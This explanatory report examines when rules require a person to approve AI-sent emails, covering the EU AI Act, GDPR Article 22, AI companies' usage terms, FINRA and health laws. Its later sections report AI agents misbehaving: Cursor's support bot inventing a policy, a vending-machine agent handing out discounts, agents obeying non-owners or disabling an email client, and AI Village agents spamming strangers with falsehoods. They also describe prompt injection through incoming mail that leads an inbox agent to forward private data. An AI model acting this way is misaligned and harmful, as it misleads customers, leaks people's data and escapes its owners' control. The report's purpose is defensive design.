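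The draft has separate clauses on automation bias awareness and testing. If the final version keeps the testing clause, a provider could no longer rely on a warning label alone. The draft also sets conditions for measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including limits on the remaining risk. These conditions could stop a software firm from selling a system with few controls and leaving the rest to a paragraph in the manual.

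Guidance for deployers is further behind. In June 2026 the law firm Hogan Lovells noted that the Commission would follow its guidelines on classification "at a later date" with guidelines on what providers and deployers must do. The July amendment then required the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26 as well. The European Union set no deadline for these, although it set one of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on regulated products. The amendment's preamble says only that supporting measures should be ready "in due time". Until the guidelines appear, deployers have the text of the Act, the draft standard and national guides such as AESIA's.

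### Criticism of the automation-bias clause

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. Their main objection is that the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, although it occurs at the deployer's workplace and many of its causes lie there. They list tiredness, workload, training, the complexity of the task and whether people must answer for their decisions. A software firm controls its product's screens and manual, but it cannot prevent a recruitment agency from giving one recruiter 200 drafts to review late on a Friday.

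They also fear that providers will treat the clause as a duty to display a notice. They think the word "effectively" in Article 14 rules out that reading, because nobody can call a measure effective without checking whether it works.

Laux and Ruschemeier partly answer the objection about who has the duty. Article 26(2) requires the agency to provide the necessary competence, training and support, and they argue that Article 14 should determine what is necessary. If automation bias matters enough for the Act to name it, a deployer that controls its causes should have to address it too. They call this reading possible and plausible. It seems the better one, since training that left out the best-known weakness of human reviewers would hardly be adequate. But no court has confirmed it. It is less certain whether the agency would also have to reduce the recruiter's workload, which might prevent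 bias without making her more aware of it.

Proving a breach would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. One wrong approval doesn't show that the recruiter relied too much on the machine, as she might have made the same mistake alone. Experiments can reveal the bias across many decisions, but recreating a company's whole review process would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the information given to reviewers and the time stamps of their decisions. A log showing 192 approvals in four minutes, for example, would suggest over-reliance.

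Even then, people may disagree about the correct decision. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider that considers its hiring system fair if it selects every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, although one more woman would have made the rates equal. The deployer might still judge the selection fair. Its overseer has to apply EU non-discrimination law, which relies more on context than on a fixed percentage, so accepting the list would not by itself prove automation bias.

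The clause could also lead providers to warn users too much. A cautious software firm might surround every ranking with warnings until recruiters override good recommendations, harming the agency and the applicants whom the system had ranked correctly. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer standards that refer to current research on how people work with AI and cover other biases too, including the tendency to distrust algorithms after seeing them err. The clause also does not apply to systems outside the high-risk class. Under the exceptions in Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a tool because it only prepares or supports a person's decision, yet people may over-rely on such tools. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before claiming an exception.

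### Criticism of the rules for deployers of agents

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act requires too little of deployers, who are closest to what an agent does. Providers must design for oversight and describe the measures, but Gardhouse et al. think the Act does not clearly require deployers to carry out complex ones. They interpret the monitoring duty as passive observation, followed by suspension if a risk appears.

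The text gives deployers more to do than this. Article 26(3) refers to the deployer's freedom to organise its resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which presupposes that it will implement them. Article 27 requires some deployers to describe to the regulator how they implement the measures, and AESIA also reads Article 14(3) as obliging the deployer to act. The criticism is stronger where the provider has given few instructions. If the software firm tells the agency only that a person should supervise the system, the agency can follow that instruction fully and still leave most of its emails unread.

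Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the controls in Article 14 suit agents. Someone must foresee what should trigger an automatic shutdown, which is difficult when an agent works in new situations. An action can be undone only if the system can return to an earlier state, and some actions can't be undone. Agents may also work faster than anyone can follow, and slowing them down for review removes part of the reason for using them.

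This objection applies to email, since a stop button can't recall a rejection that an applicant has already read. Having a person approve each email before it goes out avoids the problem. It delays only the sending, and nobody has to foresee what might go wrong. The Act permits this design but doesn't generally require it, so the choice falls to the provider that writes the instructions or the deployer that sets up the system.

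Even a careful provider may lack the information that overseers need. Many agents run on another company's general-purpose model, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not require model companies to disclose enough detail for close oversight. If the software firm does not know that the model misreads certain degrees, it cannot warn the agency, and the recruiter has no reason to recheck the applicant near the bottom of the list.

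## Which rules exclude fully automatic sending, and in which subjects?

No general law in the EU, the UK or the United States stops an AI system from sending email. The rules that exclude automatic sending depend on the decision, advice or promotion a message contains. They come mainly from data protection law, AI companies' contract terms and sector regulation, and several can apply to one email. If the recruitment agency's system runs on a large AI company's model, the 192 rejections are subject to both the GDPR and that company's terms, which require different kinds of review.

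### Data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made by organisations that are subject to the regulation and determine why and how personal data is processed. It applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on a person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. Article 22 is worded as a right of the individual, but the Court of Justice of the European Union reads it as a prohibition, so a rejected applicant need not have objected beforehand. The maximum fine for a breach is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

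The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. For health data and other special categories of data, it needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

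Under the contract exception, the EU's data protection authorities don't regard automation as necessary where a less intrusive method would work. They accepted in their 2018 guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need a fully automated sift to produce a shortlist, but a recruiter can read 200 applications in a few days. Consent would hardly help the agency either, because an applicant who must accept automated ranking to be considered at all has little real choice.

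Article 22 regulates the decision, not the email that announces it. If the recruiter reads the applications and chooses the 192 rejections herself, Article 22 does not apply, even if the AI system writes and sends all 192 emails without anyone checking them. If the system chooses the 192 and she only corrects the spelling in the emails, the decision is still solely automated, even though she approved every email. Approving the emails before they go out satisfies Article 22 only if she also reconsiders each applicant at that point, with the application in front of her and the power to change the outcome.

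Some emails carry out a decision as well as announce it. For example, a lender can withdraw a loan offer by sending an email. If an AI agent chooses which offers to withdraw and sends the emails, no person has made the decision beforehand, so someone would have to step in before the agent sends them.

### Scores that decide in practice

In December 2023 the Court of Justice extended Article 22 to companies that supply scores for others to use. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it explained the method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

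The Court held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, perform or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's action counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the borrower no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was produced. The Court left the German judges to examine whether national law authorised the scoring.

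The ruling matters if the agency sends its ranking to a client company that interviews only the top eight. The client's manager chooses whom to hire, but the ranking has already eliminated the other 192 candidates, so a court could treat the ranking as the decision. The Court gave no percentage for "strongly", so records of how often people depart from the ranking would be useful evidence. A client that has never interviewed anyone below eighth place would find it hard to argue that the ranking was only advice.

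### When a person's part counts

The 2018 guidelines warn organisations against fabricating human involvement. A decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee routinely applies an automatically generated profile without any actual influence on the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who sees only a score and a draft email does not meet this test, even if she studies them at length.

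The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court treated the decisions as solely automated because Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. An organisation that relies on human review should therefore be ready to prove what its reviewers did.

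California's privacy regulations include a comparable test, which businesses must follow from January 2027 when they use automated technology for significant decisions about people. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations allow automated decisions but require businesses to give notice and, with exceptions, let people opt out.

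### Proposed changes in the EU and new wording in the UK

Article 22 has not changed so far, but the European Commission proposed a new version in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. This proposal is separate from the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026. It keeps the same three exceptions but reverses the wording to list when an automated decision is allowed. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would weaken the argument that automation is unnecessary because the agency's recruiter could read 200 applications.

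EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, likewise believes the Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The exceptions would stay, but a looser reading of "necessary" could greatly affect lenders and employers.

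The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Organisations must follow the existing Article 22 until the two institutions adopt a final text.

The UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Under these, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

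The wording resembles the EU guidelines, but the consequence differs. In the EU, a decision that a recruiter approves without real review is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, the same decision is generally lawful if the organisation tells the applicant about it and lets her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The UK keeps the stricter rule mainly for decisions that use special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity. A British agency could therefore let its system reject 192 people and email them without review, as long as it provided those safeguards and used no special-category data.

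### OpenAI's terms

AI companies impose their own restrictions through contracts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The prohibition covers decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. Examples of sensitive areas in the policy are employment, education, housing, insurance, finance and credit, law, medicine, migration, essential government services, critical infrastructure, safety components of products, national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

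Until this autumn, the prohibition concerned decisions. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, as they stood in November 2025, referred to "high-stakes decisions", and OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to make automated decisions in sensitive domains without human involvement. OpenAI describes the latest revision as a clarification, but it makes the rule fit agents much better. An agent can do serious harm through a step that few people would call a decision, such as emailing a tenant's acceptance of a settlement to her landlord or submitting a benefits claim with the wrong income.

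The change has less obvious consequences for the agency's emails. Suppose the recruiter has decided on each rejection and the system only writes and sends the emails. A person had clearly made the high-stakes decision under the old wording, but under the new wording OpenAI could regard sending the email as a further step that needs review. This seems unlikely if the email faithfully reports her decision, since the applicant loses the job because of that decision. It becomes more plausible if the system can choose what else to put in the email, such as a reason for the rejection or a deadline for appealing.

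OpenAI does not specify who must review an action, when, or how closely. The Friday sample would probably breach the policy, because 180 of the 200 emails would never get any review. Interruptible sending is harder to assess, because only the emails the recruiter opened before they went out have had human review. Only pre-send approval guarantees that somebody handles every email, though they might not read it carefully.

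A separate clause in OpenAI's usage policies covers professional advice. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI updates usage policies* quotes the October 2025 version, which prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The current clause applies to people who build or offer AI tools that give others such advice. A company whose chatbot emails patients individual treatment advice would need to involve a doctor, though OpenAI does not define what involvement is appropriate. A doctor who checks an AI draft before writing to her own patient provides that involvement herself.

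### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation, with the authority to change it, before a customer delivers it as advice to an individual or uses it to implement a decision. A person qualifies through training or experience in the field, and needs a licence only where the law requires one for the activity. The agency could therefore have an experienced recruiter approve its rejections, but not a temp hired to click through the queue. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of the result.

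These requirements apply in eleven areas. Three mainly concern advice on law, medicine, and personal finance, including investments and taxes. The other eight mainly concern decisions about people's credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status or non-criminal case outcomes. Anthropic bans the use of its models for criminal justice decisions, even with human review.

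Anthropic has rewritten these rules several times. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited businesses from making automated decisions about people's employment, housing or credit. For legal, medical and financial advice to consumers, it required a qualified professional to review the content "prior to dissemination". A later version, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, required professional review of recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affect individuals. By August 2025, Anthropic counted employment among the uses that needed extra safeguards.

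Starting in September 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the safeguards to consumer-facing output and excluded dealings between businesses. Under that wording, an agency that sold its ranking to a client company could have argued that it needed no reviewer, even though the client would use the ranking to reject people.

The present version, in force since 12 November 2026, drops that limitation and depends on whether the output advises or decides about an individual. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications, but some changed the coverage. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the two versions and found that eleven named areas had replaced seven broad categories, and that automatically generated content for publication was no longer listed. A newsletter that an AI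 system writes and sends to subscribers therefore no longer needs review on that ground.

Anthropic's requirements do not apply when the model carries out a decision that a person has already made, or explains one that a qualified person has already given someone. They also do not apply to internal drafting, unless the draft is the recommendation that reaches the individual. Under the policy, the system can write and send rejection emails once the recruiter has decided whom to reject, but if the system ranked the applicants, a qualified person must first review the recommendation about each of them.

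Where the law permits, a customer may act without review on a recommendation to pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered, or grant a healthcare service or public benefit. The outcome must be wholly favourable, so an offer to pay half the claim does not qualify. This exception does not cover hiring or credit, so the agency must have the 8 invitations reviewed as well as the 192 rejections. That makes sense when candidates are competing, because a mistaken invitation may take a place from someone else.

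Even after human review, anyone who receives advice or a decision based on a high-risk recommendation must be told that AI helped to produce it. If the recruiter reads, corrects and sends an email, Article 50(1) of the AI Act may not require a notice, but Anthropic's terms would still require the agency to disclose the AI's role.

### Google, Microsoft and the limits of contracts

Google and Microsoft use looser wording. The December 2024 version of Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI bans automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk domains "without human supervision", and its examples include employment, healthcare, finance, law, housing, insurance and social welfare. Microsoft's code of conduct for its enterprise AI services, as it read in 2025, requires "appropriate human oversight" of decisions that may cause injury or have a consequential effect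 on someone's legal or financial position, opportunities or human rights. It does not list subjects.

A person who watches outgoing email and can stop it might count as supervising in Google's sense. In Baum and Laux's terms, these policies can be read as accepting a switch, while Anthropic's requires a gate. An agency that changes its AI supplier may therefore have to change its review process, even if the emails stay the same.

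These terms bind only the supplier's customers and the people who use products built on its models. A rejected applicant cannot normally enforce a contract between the agency and an AI company, and the usual penalty for a breach is losing access. Rijo points out that Anthropic now reserves the right to act when it suspects a breach, whereas previously it had to learn of one. OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners, and Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for some government customers. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own servers may have no comparable term to follow, but that does not exempt it from Article 22.

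Contract terms also change faster than statutes. Both companies announced their latest rules in October 2026 and put them into effect in November, so customers had about a month to prepare. Legislators gave users of high-risk systems years to prepare for the AI Act. A business that designs its approval step around one supplier's wording will probably have to revise that step.

### Investment messages in the United States

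Broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for American investors, had rules on reviewing outgoing messages long before AI could write them. Their self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), said in 2024 that its rules apply whether a person or a machine generates a message. What the rules require depends mostly on how many people receive the message.

FINRA's Rule 2210 generally requires a registered principal, meaning a supervisor who has passed the required examination, to approve a message before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days. A firm therefore cannot let an AI system automatically email 200 retail customers to recommend a fund. The exceptions include messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services.

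A message to 25 or fewer retail investors is correspondence, which the firm supervises under Rule 3110. The firm must have written procedures for reviewing correspondence, but it may decide, based on risk, which messages to review and whether to review them before or after sending. If it does not review everything in advance, it must train staff in the procedures and check that staff follow them. Many firms review a sample of messages or the ones that software flags. The rules therefore expressly allow something like the Friday sample for these messages.

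FINRA also addresses superficial review. The firm's records must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on a significant problem, and "merely opening" a message does not count as reviewing it. OpenAI's policy and Article 14 of the AI Act are less specific. But a reviewer could still satisfy FINRA's record-keeping rule after reading a message poorly, because the record doesn't show how much she understood.

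FINRA's threshold of 25 recipients suits newsletters better than AI agents. An agent could write a different email to each of 200 customers, and the firm might argue that each one is correspondence to a single person. If the emails all promote the same fund with slightly different openings, FINRA would have good reason to treat them as one retail communication. If the agent tailors its recommendations to each customer, the firm's argument is stronger, but a customer might act on an email that nobody at the firm has read. A bad personal recommendation can cost a retired customer more than a bland circular would, and FINRA's advance-approval requirement does not reflect that difference. Other rules do govern the quality of the recommendation, including the federal duty to act in the customer's best interest.

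### Health messages and legal advice

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, encourages human review of AI-generated messages but does not require it. The law applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information. An email must begin with a prominent notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

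A clinic may therefore send an AI-written explanation of a blood test automatically if it includes the notice and the contact instructions. AB 3030 does not cover messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters. It exempts reviewed messages from the notice but does not define how thorough the review has to be. A doctor may spend only five seconds on an explanation, yet the patient who depends on that review gets no notice and may assume it was careful.

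Another Californian law of the same date, SB 1120, is stricter but governs decisions about care. Health insurers may not let AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another competent, licensed health professional must make that decision. SB 1120 does not require anyone to read the email that reports a refusal.

An Illinois law signed in August 2025 bars licensed therapists from letting AI interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication, or produce treatment recommendations that the therapist has not reviewed and approved. An AI system therefore cannot answer a client's email about her panic attacks on its own. It can help with appointment reminders, billing and messages about practical arrangements. This is one of the few laws that exclude automatic sending because of a message's content, whether or not the message contains a decision.

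For lawyers, the restriction follows from general professional duties. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, advises them to verify AI output to a degree that suits the tool and the task. The opinion has no legal force, since each state sets its own rules of conduct, and it does not require lawyers to approve every email. A law firm could automate a meeting reminder, but it could hardly meet its duty of competence if it sent a client individual advice that no lawyer had read.

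### Dismissal and credit under newer EU laws

Two EU directives have recently added specific rules to those in Article 22. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital platform, such as a food courier or driver. This rule applies even if the worker consents, whereas consent might lift the restriction in Article 22. Software may still send the notice once a person has decided.

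The new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, provides for human review after a credit decision, but does not itself require anyone to approve the decision email before it is sent. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can request human intervention, which includes an explanation, a chance to give their view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if a loan officer approved the refusal, because the assessment need only involve automated processing.

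### Sensitive categories and the review they need

The table lists the main rules by subject. Where two apply, the organisation has to satisfy both.

| Subject | Source of the rule | Form of review |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring in the EU | Article 22 GDPR | A person with real influence decides, unless an exception applies |
| Hiring, credit, housing, insurance and public benefits, using Claude | Anthropic's terms | A qualified person reviews the recommendation before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some favourable outcomes |
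| High-stakes actions in sensitive areas, using OpenAI's models | OpenAI's terms | Human review, with no set timing or qualification |
| Consumer credit in the EU | Article 22 GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive | A human decision or an exception, and a further review on request |
| Suspension or dismissal of platform workers in the EU | Platform Work Directive | A person takes the decision |
| Investments in the US | FINRA Rules 2210 and 3110 | Approval before use for most messages to more than 25 retail investors, risk-based review for the rest |
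| Clinical messages in California | AB 3030 | Optional review by a licensed provider, which removes the AI notice |
| Therapy in Illinois | State law on AI in therapy | A licensed professional communicates with the client and approves any AI recommendation |

None of these rules stops an AI system from sending meeting reminders, order confirmations, delivery updates or answers about opening hours. They don't cover ordinary sales emails either, although laws on consent and unsubscribing still apply, and OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit spam even if a person has reviewed it.

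Even some serious messages can go out automatically. An American lender that refuses consumer credit must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application, and either give the specific reasons or explain how to get them. The federal rule, Regulation B, does not require a person to make the decision or read the letter. If state law and the AI model's terms of use don't require human involvement either, only the lender's own policy would.

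## Why should sending an email need a person's approval?

Where no statute or contract requires human review, an organisation has to decide for itself whether a person should approve its AI system's emails. There are five main arguments for approval. A sent email cannot reliably be recalled, and it can commit the organisation legally or disclose personal data. Outsiders can also manipulate an agent that reads their mail, and one fault can repeat across thousands of messages. Only the argument about manipulation supports approving every message, and only for certain agents. The others support approving some messages, and often a simpler safeguard would protect better.

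### Taking an email back

Gmail's "undo send" holds a message briefly so that the sender can cancel it before it leaves. The delay is five seconds by default and thirty at most (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). After that, the message can't be recalled, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. The button helps someone who notices a missing attachment just after clicking "send", but it does little for an AI agent's email, because there may be nobody watching the screen when it goes.

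Microsoft's email service for organisations can recall a delivered message by deleting it from the recipient's mailbox, but Microsoft's *Recall an email message that you sent in Outlook* limits this to a sender and recipient in the same organisation. In August 2026 Microsoft began extending recall to other organisations that use its service. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) explains that the extension works only if the recipient's organisation has switched it on and put the sender's organisation on a list. For a message to a Gmail or Proton address, the sender still "can do nothing about it", according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026). Job applicants usually write from personal accounts, so recall would seldom help the recruitment agency.

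A recall can also succeed only after the recipient has read the email. In 2024 Microsoft added optional notices for recipients, because recalled messages had been disappearing from mailboxes without explanation and confusing people, some of whom had already read them.

The agency can then correct the email only by sending another. If it gave the wrong time for an interview, a correction an hour later probably repairs the damage. If it rejected the wrong applicant, she may have accepted another job before the correction arrives. If it attached a list of other applicants' salaries, a correction cannot undo the disclosure.

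Sending an email cannot be undone, which is a good reason to check it first when a correction would not be enough. This does not mean that a person has to do the checking. Software can confirm that an address matches the applicant's file, and does so more consistently than a recruiter. A recruiter is more useful when the check needs judgement, such as whether a foreign degree meets the requirements of the job.

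### Messages that commit the sender

Some emails have legal effects, such as a letting agency's notice to a tenant, an insurer's refusal of a claim, or a shop's promise of a refund. The organisation may have to answer for such an email even if an AI system wrote it and no employee read it.

The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On the day their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline did not pay it. An employee later conceded that the chatbot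 had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

The ruling carries limited weight as precedent because, as Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision. It also concerned a website rather than email, and Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, rather than a binding promise, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The same reasoning would seem to cover an email, but reasonable care need not mean that a person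 approves every reply. A chatbot that could only quote the airline's page on bereavement fares would have given Moffatt the right answer without anyone approving it.

A similar error went out by email in April 2025. Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, was logging users out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that customers who asked why received an email from "Sam", who called the logouts expected behaviour under a new login policy. eWeek reported that the email described "one device per subscription" as a security feature. There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI system. Some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions, though Goldman gives no number.

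Michael Truell, a cofounder, apologised publicly. The company refunded the developer who had raised the problem and traced the logouts to a software fault on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. It also began labelling AI replies to support emails. A label may make customers more careful, but the labelled answer can still be false. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

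If Sam's email had needed approval, an experienced support worker would probably have stopped it, because she would never have heard of the policy. A new colleague might have approved it, since the policy neatly explained what the customer was seeing. Software that let the system state a policy only by quoting the company's published terms would have helped both of them.

Recipients may also press an agent for commitments. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine and gave steep discounts when employees prompted it to. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, a later version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An agent that negotiates by email could likewise grant refunds too freely. A company can set a refund limit in the software, say €50 per customer, and have a person approve any refund above it.

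The legal argument for approval is strongest when an email would make, refuse or end a commitment before anyone has decided to do so. It hardly applies to an order confirmation, which repeats terms the customer has already accepted.

### Mail that reaches the wrong person

An accurate email can still do harm if it goes to the wrong address. The UK regulator, the ICO, lists this as an example of a personal-data breach in *What is an accidental personal information breach?* Under the GDPR, an organisation must record every such breach and, if it puts anyone at risk, report it to the regulator within 72 hours.

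These mistakes are common. Irish organisations reported 6,521 breaches in 2025, and half of the cases arose from post or email sent to the wrong recipient, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In the UK, misdirected email alone made up 21% of the incidents reported in the last quarter of 2024, more than any other kind, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025). The ODPA's *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025* shows that misdirected email was also the most common kind of breach in Guernsey a year later.

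Australia's national regulator, the OAIC, counted 71 breaches from emails sent to the wrong recipient in the second half of 2024, which was 42% of the breaches caused by human error. In the next six months, human error caused 193 of 532 breaches, according to Kind, the privacy commissioner. The law firm Sparke Helmore attributes 44% of those 193 to misdirected email, which would be about 85 breaches.

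People appear to have caused most of these breaches without using AI. The Data Protection Commission blames poor working practices and human error, and Osterman Research mentions email programs that autocomplete addresses. None of the figures shows how many emails went to the right person, so an organisation can't use them to judge whether its staff or its AI system would make fewer mistakes. The Commission judged that 55% of the breaches reported to it posed little or no risk to the people affected.

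The figures do suggest that a glance from a colleague is a weak defence. If the agency has two applicants called Anna Keller, the recruiter may approve an email to the wrong one because the name looks right. Software could take the address directly from the application, so that the language model never chooses it, and could hold back any attachment from another applicant's file. It could also send each applicant a separate email, so that recipients couldn't see each other's addresses. In the second half of 2024, the OAIC counted 13 breaches in which a sender had exposed addresses this way, and half of those affected 47 people or more.

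Neither safeguard works if the stored address is wrong. The Data Protection Commission describes a 2021 case in which someone who was not a Vodafone customer told the company it had added their email address to a customer's account. Vodafone did nothing about it for two years. An employee approving emails to that customer would have seen the address on file and had no reason to doubt it.

Approval makes more sense when the content is unusual or especially private, such as when an agent is about to send a medical report to someone it has never written to before. For most other mail, limiting which addresses the agent can send to probably prevents more breaches than having a person review each email.

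### Agents that read strangers' mail

An AI agent that reads incoming email may follow instructions that a stranger has put in a message. The language model receives both its own instructions and the email as text, and it can't reliably distinguish which text it should follow. This is called prompt injection, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it as a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of language models.

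Meta gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email tells it to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Three properties of the assistant make this possible:

- It processes text from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can communicate with outsiders or change something outside the conversation.

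Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session, the period in which the model works with the same accumulated text. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not run unsupervised, and Meta calls for a person's approval "or another reliable means of validation".

The recruitment agency's system has all three: it reads applications from strangers, searches a database of applicants, and sends email outside the agency. Meta suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, but the agency can't do that because it wants strangers to apply. Meta also suggests allowing messages only to trusted recipients. The agency could let its system email only people who have applied, but the attacker may well be one of them.

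Separating the applications looks more promising. If the system read each one in a fresh session without access to the rest, a malicious CV might still raise its own ranking, but it couldn't extract anyone else's data. The step that compares applicants would also have to receive only scores, not the text of the CVs. This design would make the security argument for having a person approve every email much weaker.

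Until the agency makes such a change, the argument covers all of the system's outgoing mail, whatever the subject. Even an agent that only arranges meetings needs approval if it reads outsiders' messages and can see a private calendar. The reviewer must see the real recipient, the full text and every attachment. Exempting internal mail may still allow leaks. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, describes how an agent that can email only its own user without approval could leak files through images in the message.

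Meta's rule is design advice, not an experimental finding. Its logic is sound, because an agent that cannot send anything cannot leak data by sending it. But Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and that approval can be "disruptive or ineffective" for an agent working in the background. For such cases, it is looking into having other AI systems supervise the agent. Meta also says the rule does not protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes, so an assistant that follows it could still invent a login policy.

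An agent can fail without receiving a hidden instruction or sending a message. In the eleven case studies of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), some agents complied with people who were not their owners. One agent, in a conflict over keeping information confidential, disabled its entire email client because it had no tool for deleting emails, and it never properly checked that the information was gone. An approval step for outgoing mail would not have prevented this, but limits on the agent's other tools might have.

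### One fault in many emails

An AI system can repeat the same mistake in every message it writes before anyone complains. If the agency's system misreads a particular foreign degree, it will probably do so for every applicant who has that degree, whatever the vacancy.

Some of the best-documented cases of unwanted email from AI agents come from AI Village, a public experiment that gives agents their own computers, internet access and open-ended goals. According to the project's own account, AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks in 2025. Most contained factual errors or other falsehoods.

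On 25 December 2025, the AI agents' goal was to perform "random acts of kindness", and one of them sent an effusive thank-you email to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) documents Pike's furious response. According to the project's summary in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, the agents took their goal to mean "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". They changed course after two other well-known programmers complained. Gizmodo reported that Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, acknowledged that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but defended the value of watching how agents pursue open-ended goals.

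More cases followed in 2026. According to Tom's Guide, AI agents, including one that called itself Isabella Cognita, wrote to researchers who study machine consciousness. Another agent, which managed a café in Stockholm, often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order when it made a mistake. Willison considers such experiments unethical because they take up the time of people who never agreed to take part.

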